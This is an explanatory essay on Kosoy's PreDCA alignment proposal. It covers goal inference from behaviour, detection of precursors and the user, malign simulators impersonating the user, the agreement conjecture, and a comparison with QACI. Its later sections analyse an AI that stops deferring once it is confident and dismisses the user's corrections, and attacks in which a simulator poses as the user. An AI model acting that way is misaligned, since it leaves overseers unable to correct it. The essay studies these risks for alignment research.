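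If Alice smokes so much that 1 random policy in 32 does as well for her health as she does, the simple candidate's g falls to 5 and its total to 2. The rival now wins by 2 to 1. So the rule treats a weak habit as an error and a strong one as a value, and most smokers don't see their habit that way. The rule has a partial defence, because a policy covers what Alice would do in every situation, including one where somebody shows her what smoking does to her lungs. If she would then stop, the simple candidate gets credit for it.

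The value of g also depends on the baseline distribution from which policies are drawn. A doorstop never moves, while almost all policies drawn uniformly at random move at some point, so a uniform baseline would give the doorstop a very large g for the simple goal of staying still. Under a simplicity prior, "do nothing" is one of the most likely policies, so g is small. More generally, a simplicity baseline keeps g close to or below the number of bits needed to describe the policy. The loss function that only rewards acting exactly like the table takes about that many bits to describe, so its total is close to zero.

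Armstrong and Mindermann use contrived goals of this kind to argue that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, and the rule does exclude some perverse readings. If Alice were trying to ruin her health and always failing, nearly every random policy would do at least as well at that goal, so that goal's g would be close to zero. But this result depends on the assumption that agents are competent.

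It may also miss values that a person has no power to act on. Suppose Alice cares about distant galaxies but can do nothing that affects them. Including them in L makes L more complex without increasing g, so the AI, which may be able to reach those galaxies, would have no reason to protect them. Again, though, her policy covers situations in which someone offers her the chance to save a galaxy, so her concern could be detected with a prior that gives such situations enough weight. How much of it would be detected depends on the choice of prior, which nobody has made.

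The choice of programming language, which affects K(L), and the choice of prior could both change the inferred goal. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to assign a goal to a rock, but expects the inferred goal to become stable as g grows. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that, in the extreme case of AIXI, if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions should be roughly equivalent near any given future. Kosoy later marked the conjecture false as stated, but noted that other versions might be true.

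Superimitation may also fail to improve on the agent it imitates. The AI can presumably infer a goal exactly only as g goes to infinity, but an agent in that limit already acts optimally, so the AI can't do better. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill. Kosoy prefers to solve this by giving the AI a better computer than the person has, so that it can work out consequences the person couldn't. This would give the AI an advantage, but no theorem yet shows that the advantage outweighs the errors.

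### Agents that could have prevented the AI

PreDCA starts by looking for precursors. Under a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of the AI if H has some policy σ that, if followed, would mean the AI's source code G never runs. Alice, who built the AI, is a precursor because she could have left the computer switched off. Her grandparents also qualify, as does a bear that could have eaten them. Agents that the AI creates don't qualify, because the AI searches for precursors before supposing anything about its own policy, and a program whose existence depends on that policy doesn't yet count as running.

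The definition depends on whether a program fails to run, which the 2021 bridge transform can never establish. Under that version, we can only test whether G *might* not run once H follows σ. The 2025 version lets us apply the definition literally.

Supposing that Alice refuses to build the AI works like supposing that it rains. The AI keeps only the contributions that put no weight on her building it. If Θ makes it certain that she builds it, only the empty contribution is left. It carries no information about whether G runs, so the definition fails for Alice, the most obvious precursor.

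Kosoy suggests that hypotheses with this certainty may be too complicated to matter. But a hypothesis that leaves Alice's choice completely open is also a problem. Its worst case is that the AI never exists, whatever policy the AI follows, so the hypothesis may stop influencing what the AI does. Detection works best if Alice's decision depends on what she expects the AI to do, so that the AI's policy affects whether the AI exists.

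The patch is to consider coarser versions of Θ as well, which Kosoy calls soft counterfactuals. For example, suppose Θ has seven eighths of the weight and a coarser hypothesis has the other eighth. The coarser hypothesis leaves Alice's choice open, but under it G runs only if she builds it. If Alice refuses, Θ contributes nothing and the coarser hypothesis keeps its eighth, which the AI rescales to one. The AI then finds that G might never run, so Alice is a precursor.

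This depends on which coarser versions count. The simplest is total uncertainty about everything, under which G may run no matter what Alice does. A simplicity prior gives that version substantial weight, and Kosoy hasn't shown that the more useful ones outweigh it. Kosoy lists possible major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors among the proposal's main weaknesses.

### Picking out the user

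A list of everyone who could have prevented the AI is far too long, so Kosoy added a test of causal closeness. For example, if the AI shows one of eight symbols at random on its screen and Alice reads it correctly, her observation carries three bits of information about the AI's action. The test also works in the other direction, from Alice's actions to what the AI's camera records.

Alice sees the screen and answers within seconds. A colleague down the hall might hear about the symbol and respond within an hour, while a response from an alien four light years away would take at least eight years to arrive. So the AI can fix a time soon after it starts and identify the precursors that it could have affected, and that could have affected it, before then. If several qualify, the AI chooses the one with which it shares the most information. The measure of shared information has to allow for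 a camera recording only a little of what happens in Alice's nervous system.

Kosoy has also sketched a way to define causal influence using only the bridge transform, applied twice. The first application determines which facts about Alice's program are manifest. The second treats those facts as the physical state and determines which other programs they depend on.

In the 2023 version, the AI starts running in a room with its user, and any agent within a certain causal distance of the AI counts as a candidate. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents, and that designers must set the threshold for what counts as an agent carefully, since a nearby fly could otherwise qualify. If a colleague stood next to Alice, the colleague would count as a second user, and the AI would discard the hypothesis that contains them both, even though it is true.

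### Sorting precursors and combining their goals

The original PreDCA relied on a classifier that would label each precursor benign (humans), irrelevant (animals and earlier AIs) or malign (beings who simulate the AI to control it). The AI would discard any hypothesis that contained a malign precursor. The classifier could use g, since a being able to simulate our world would probably score far above the human range. It could also use each agent's apparent computing resources and a rough model of the human brain.

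Nobody has built such a classifier, and Kosoy admitted having no concrete plan for one, because building it requires knowledge from outside computer science. A malign simulator could also try to look human, and a rough model of the brain might not be enough to expose it. Kosoy later came to think that the classifier was unnecessary, but this depends on the agreement conjecture discussed below being true.

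Once the AI has found the right people, it has to combine the goals it infers under different hypotheses. One of Kosoy's suggestions is a vote weighted by each hypothesis's prior. The 2023 version adds Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback policy. Suppose one policy gives two possible users gains of 8 and 1, while a second gives each of them 4. The first has the larger total, 9 against 8, but the AI chooses the second because its product is larger, 16 against 8. This protects the AI somewhat against having identified the wrong user.

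### Alice as she was

If the AI served whatever Alice wants now, it could make its task easier by changing her, for example by giving her a drug that left her content with anything. Kosoy therefore has the AI infer its loss function only from people as they were before it could influence them. Altering Alice later doesn't change what she was before, so the AI gains nothing by doing it.

A snapshot is enough because the AI treats Alice as a program, and that program determines what she would have done in any situation. But many programs are consistent with what she has actually done. The summary *PreDCA* proposes choosing the one with the highest g − K(L), which again assumes that she is good at pursuing something simple.

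The AI still has to work out what Alice was like from the evidence that remains. It gains nothing by burning her letters, for the same reason that the robot gained nothing by covering its camera. But other people might forge or destroy evidence. Defenders of the proposal reply that a capable AI would notice the traces this leaves, but nobody has established a limit on how much evidence could be permanently lost.

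Another worry is that a snapshot would fix Alice's present opinions forever. Kosoy doesn't consider this a serious problem, because if Alice wants people to be able to change their minds, that wish is part of her loss function. This is a good answer for values she already holds, but a weaker one for values she would acquire only through experiences she hasn't had. The AI would try to prevent those changes unless her present values favor them.

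### Behaviour and private thought

Alice's inputs and outputs are hard to define. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether they are light on the retina and movements of muscles, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or the cortex, and whether they include her inner monologue. In Kosoy's scheme, nobody would have to draw this boundary by hand. The AI would use the bridge transform to identify which programs are running, and g to identify which of them are agents. Kosoy says nobody yet knows what this would pick out in a real human.

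The measure can capture more than outward behaviour. Although g depends on a policy and uses the source code mainly to locate the agent, the policy includes which computations the agent runs on a computer of its own. Suppose two people each give a stranger some money, but one first imagined the stranger's evening and the other first checked who was watching. If these thoughts count as computations that each person chose to run, their policies differ even though their outward actions were the same. Kosoy suspects that a developed version of the theory would treat some of our mental life as chosen computations. Values would then depend partly on what someone thinks, though still not on which neurons do the thinking.

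Martín Soto, who wrote a critique of PreDCA, doubted that the bridge transform finds running programs. One program might look for a proof that a theory is consistent, while another simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the theory is inconsistent, and outputs whether the person screamed. Each program's output determines the other's, so a computer that runs only the proof search might seem to contain a person. Kosoy replied that a real person, or a full simulation of one, produces many other outputs along the way, none of which the proof search determines. This reply works provided the AI looks for people using those detailed outputs rather than a single bit.

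### Simulators who pose as the user

Physicalism was meant to weaken the simulation argument from the first section. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel call the being that runs the simulation Mu. Mu aims to trick the AI into doing something irreversible. An AI that takes its goals from its user has an extra weakness, because it will adopt Mu's goals if Mu can pass for the user.

Soto suggested that Mu could slow the simulation down and read the AI's outputs before the simulated Alice does, which would put Mu causally closer to the AI than she is. Kosoy answered that the simulation must match what the AI sees, or the AI will reject it. The simulation therefore has to compute Alice and the AI responding to each other, in a loop as tight as the real one. If Mu also gets inside the threshold, the hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it.

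Soto then proposed that Mu could delay Alice's signals too slightly for the AI to notice. Kosoy replied that such a delay would leave Alice within the threshold. Kosoy was more concerned about a crude simulation, good enough to fool the camera but too coarse for the AI to recognise Alice as an agent. Mu would then be the only user left. The AI might need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent" to handle this case, and Kosoy has not worked one out. Until someone does, the crude simulation seems to be the best remaining attack.

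### What the agreement conjecture would have to show

Kosoy hopes to replace these case-by-case replies with a proof of the agreement conjecture mentioned earlier. The fuller form of the conjecture covers physicalist agents that start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Cartesian agents can disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, so that simulators have more reason to simulate what she sees. A Cartesian Alice will then find it much more plausible that she is in a simulation than Bob will find it that he is. Now suppose both are physicalists and Alice watches Bob closely. Anyone who simulates what she sees has to simulate Bob too. Bob looks for himself wherever his program runs, so he expects to find himself in that simulation as often as she does. They should therefore give it similar credence. On AXRP, Kosoy describes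 the malign simulation as this kind of disagreement, in which an AI and its user see the same evidence but only the AI concludes that it is being simulated.

If the AI and Alice must agree, every hypothesis the AI settles on will contain her as its user and be one she could accept herself. This matters because Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it does well by the user's loss function *according to the user's beliefs*. The AI may learn much more than Alice knows, but it should start from the beliefs she starts with.

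The conjecture assumes that Alice is a physicalist agent and that her prior resembles the AI's. It is unclear whether people are physicalist agents. Differences between priors fade as evidence accumulates, unless an early mistake is irreversible, and the real world has many irreversible mistakes. In an early statement of the conjecture, Kosoy added that the two agents might also need similar goals. The argument would then be circular, because the AI is supposed to get Alice's goals by agreeing with her about the world. Kosoy thought this might make the whole thing "a useless tautology", or that the loop might resolve favourably.

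A theorem about beliefs would also not cover the process that forms them. AI researchers worry that a learning system may produce a separate agent inside itself, with its own aims. Kosoy argues that in this design such an agent would have to take the form of a hypothesis, so ruling out bad hypotheses would rule it out too. Soto objected that it could arise instead in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. Kosoy replied that people will have proved, or at least have good reason to believe, that the AI's algorithm converges to the right hypothesis. Another critic complained that this assumes the hard part is already done. The complaint is fair if the proposal claims to address the problem, but Kosoy has always said that the learning theory has to come first.

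The proposal also inherits any faults in infra-Bayesianism, which *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* examined in 2023. The worst-case decision rule is an obvious thing to doubt. Kosoy conjectures that a short list of axioms might single out this rule, and thinks a proof would do much to settle whether it is the correct choice. Some of the proposal would survive without infra-Bayesianism, because researchers can study superimitation with ordinary Cartesian agents, and Kosoy recommends starting there. But finding the user inside a physical hypothesis depends on the bridge transform, which gives useless answers under ordinary probability.

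### People with more than one set of goals

One objection is that Alice may have no single loss function for the AI to find. Kosoy's main reply is that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have fairly definite values. This assumption is an approximation, like the concept of the sun's centre of mass, which is useful although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Kosoy also points out that people who learn about their own irrational behaviour tend to recognise it as irrational and change it, which suggests that the behaviour was a mistake rather than something they wanted.

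These arguments justify looking for a loss function. They don't show that g − K(L) will find the right one, as Alice's smoking illustrates.

People may also consist of several agents with different aims, or want different things at different times. Kosoy thinks these parts might cooperate well enough to act as one agent, and would extend the theory if they don't. In an older exchange about inferring goals, a critic raised the same question about a committee. Kosoy showed that if a committee always chooses options that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, its choices maximise some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The critic answered that real committees haven't reached such efficient compromises. Most people haven't either. For example, someone who diets all week and overeats every Sunday serves both her goals badly, and her behaviour may not maximise any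 weighted sum of the two.

### When the AI stops deferring

An AI that is unsure what Alice wants has a reason to ask her. Once it is confident that it has found her and inferred her loss function, it will defer to her only as far as that loss function requires. Kosoy lists this among PreDCA's main weaknesses, but replies that "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to accept correction, is too poorly defined to say what solving it would involve. Tools that let people inspect the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger. Kosoy also mentions a "Hippocratic principle", meant to stop the AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

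The reply doesn't deal with the worst case, in which the AI is confident and wrong. If it has decided that smoking is one of Alice's values, it treats her protests as more behaviour to explain, and it has inferred its goal from a time before she made them. Taking goals from the past prevents anyone from tampering with them, but it also prevents Alice from correcting them.

So it matters a great deal when anyone would consider the theory ready to use. In 2026, a commentator worried that Kosoy and Appel might decide on their own that they had specified alignment properly and build a superintelligent AI based on COSI. Kosoy, answering also for the research group CORAL, said that they do hope to build one, under four conditions:

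- The theory is much more developed than it is now.
- Researchers have tested its assumptions in theory, by reducing them to a simple core, working out their implications, and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Researchers have tested the assumptions in practice, by building small models and examining them with tools that come out of the theory.
- Waiting for stronger evidence is no longer possible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree to a pause.

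Kosoy added that the group would support a global moratorium that applied to itself, but wouldn't otherwise promise to wait for an academic consensus. Appel might take a different view. The second and third conditions would catch many errors in the rule for inferring goals, since researchers could test the rule on small agents whose goals they already know. The fourth condition is unrelated to whether the theory is right, and in a race it would put pressure on the group's judgement about the other three.

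### Asking instead of inferring

Question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), proposed by Tamsin Leake of the alignment group Orthogonal, is another way to define an AI's goal through a computation. A person's computer generates a large random file, the person reads it, and they later save a second file as their answer. The AI's goal is defined by what the second file would have contained if the first had held a question instead of random data. Each answer can become the next question, so the person can in effect think for a very long time. The process stops when the person gives a final answer containing a mathematical formula for scoring the AI's possible actions.

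Leake took two ideas from PreDCA. One is to describe the universe from outside and then look for the relevant people in it, and the other is to use a version of the user from before the AI existed. The main difference is that QACI searches for files instead of agents. A one-gigabyte file contains eight billion random bits, so an exact copy is very unlikely to appear anywhere by chance, whereas it is hard to guarantee that a search for agents won't return a fly or the process of evolution. QACI also doesn't need g, because the person states what they want and nobody has to decide whether a habit such as smoking was a mistake.

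But the AI must predict in some detail what the person would write, and on the computationalist stance a detailed enough prediction would bring that person into existence, perhaps many thousands of times over. The result also depends on how well one person can reason through a long chain of questions, and on whether their final formula means what they intended. Kosoy's method, by contrast, could in principle pick up values that Alice has never managed to put into words.
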